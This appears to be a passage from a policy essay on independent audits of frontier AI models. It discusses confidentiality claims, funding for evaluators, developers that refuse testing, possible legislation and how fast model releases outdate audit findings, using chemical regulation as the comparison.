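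Criminals might also use a published score to find the model most helpful to them. If the developer can quickly fix a serious weakness, the regulator could delay publishing the score for a few weeks. The delay should have a fixed end and appear on the public list, because otherwise it would have the same effect as a confidentiality claim.

Audits are expensive, but reviewing the confidentiality claims in them should not be. If ten developers each published four reports a year with ten claims in each, the reviewer would have 400 claims a year to decide. EPA received 1,948 new cases in the six months to April 2025, so this workload would be about a tenth of EPA's. AI claims may take longer to judge, but a small expert staff could probably manage.

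Audits need funding that does not depend on pleasing the developer. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, pay into a common fund for independent assessments. That would make evaluators less financially dependent on the particular developer they assess, although the industry as a whole would still be paying.

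### Developers that refuse the test

A developer that dislikes the rules can refuse a voluntary evaluation. Some rules can still work without a law because an evaluator can write them into its contract. These include the protected facts, the right to publish, the statement about redactions and the secrecy of the questions. SecureBio's testing of several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that developers will accept such terms.

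Public promises may also help. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, and that Sam Altman has promised to give evaluators access similar to that of OpenAI's employees. Neither promise binds other companies, and either chief executive could withdraw his.

Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise for cases where a developer insists on being able to stop publication. The developer could block the findings, but the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of its work. They do not recommend letting developers block findings, but this compromise would still be better than the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which let a company withdraw without any public announcement.

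Penalties, a binding review and automatic release all need legislation. Some governments have begun to make outside inspection compulsory. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. A draft EU rule would specify that the Commission can access a model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the draft because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

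### Products that change every few months

A chemical stays the same after it is tested, but a developer may alter an AI model several times in a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If a reviewer took the 90 days that TSCA allows and the developer replaced its model after 110, the public would have only 20 days to use the information before the model was out of date. Deadlines borrowed from chemical law would therefore keep almost all information confidential for most of the time it was useful.

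Shorter deadlines create a problem because a secret can remain valuable after the model is replaced. A developer may use the same training method in five successive versions, and a claim that expired with the first would expose the method too early. The developer should therefore be able to renew a claim by explaining why the secret still matters.

Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, those about the surrounding systems more slowly, and those about how the company makes decisions most slowly. So an evaluator could repeat the biological test with every major release and review the company's decision-making once a year. Each report would list the changes that would invalidate its conclusion, such as a new filter or access to new tools.

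Publishing a weakness in an AI system's filter can make the filter less effective, whereas a solvent is no more toxic after its toxicity is published. The rules for AI therefore need to let evaluators withhold the details of a weakness, but its existence and how much it changes the evaluator's conclusion should remain public.
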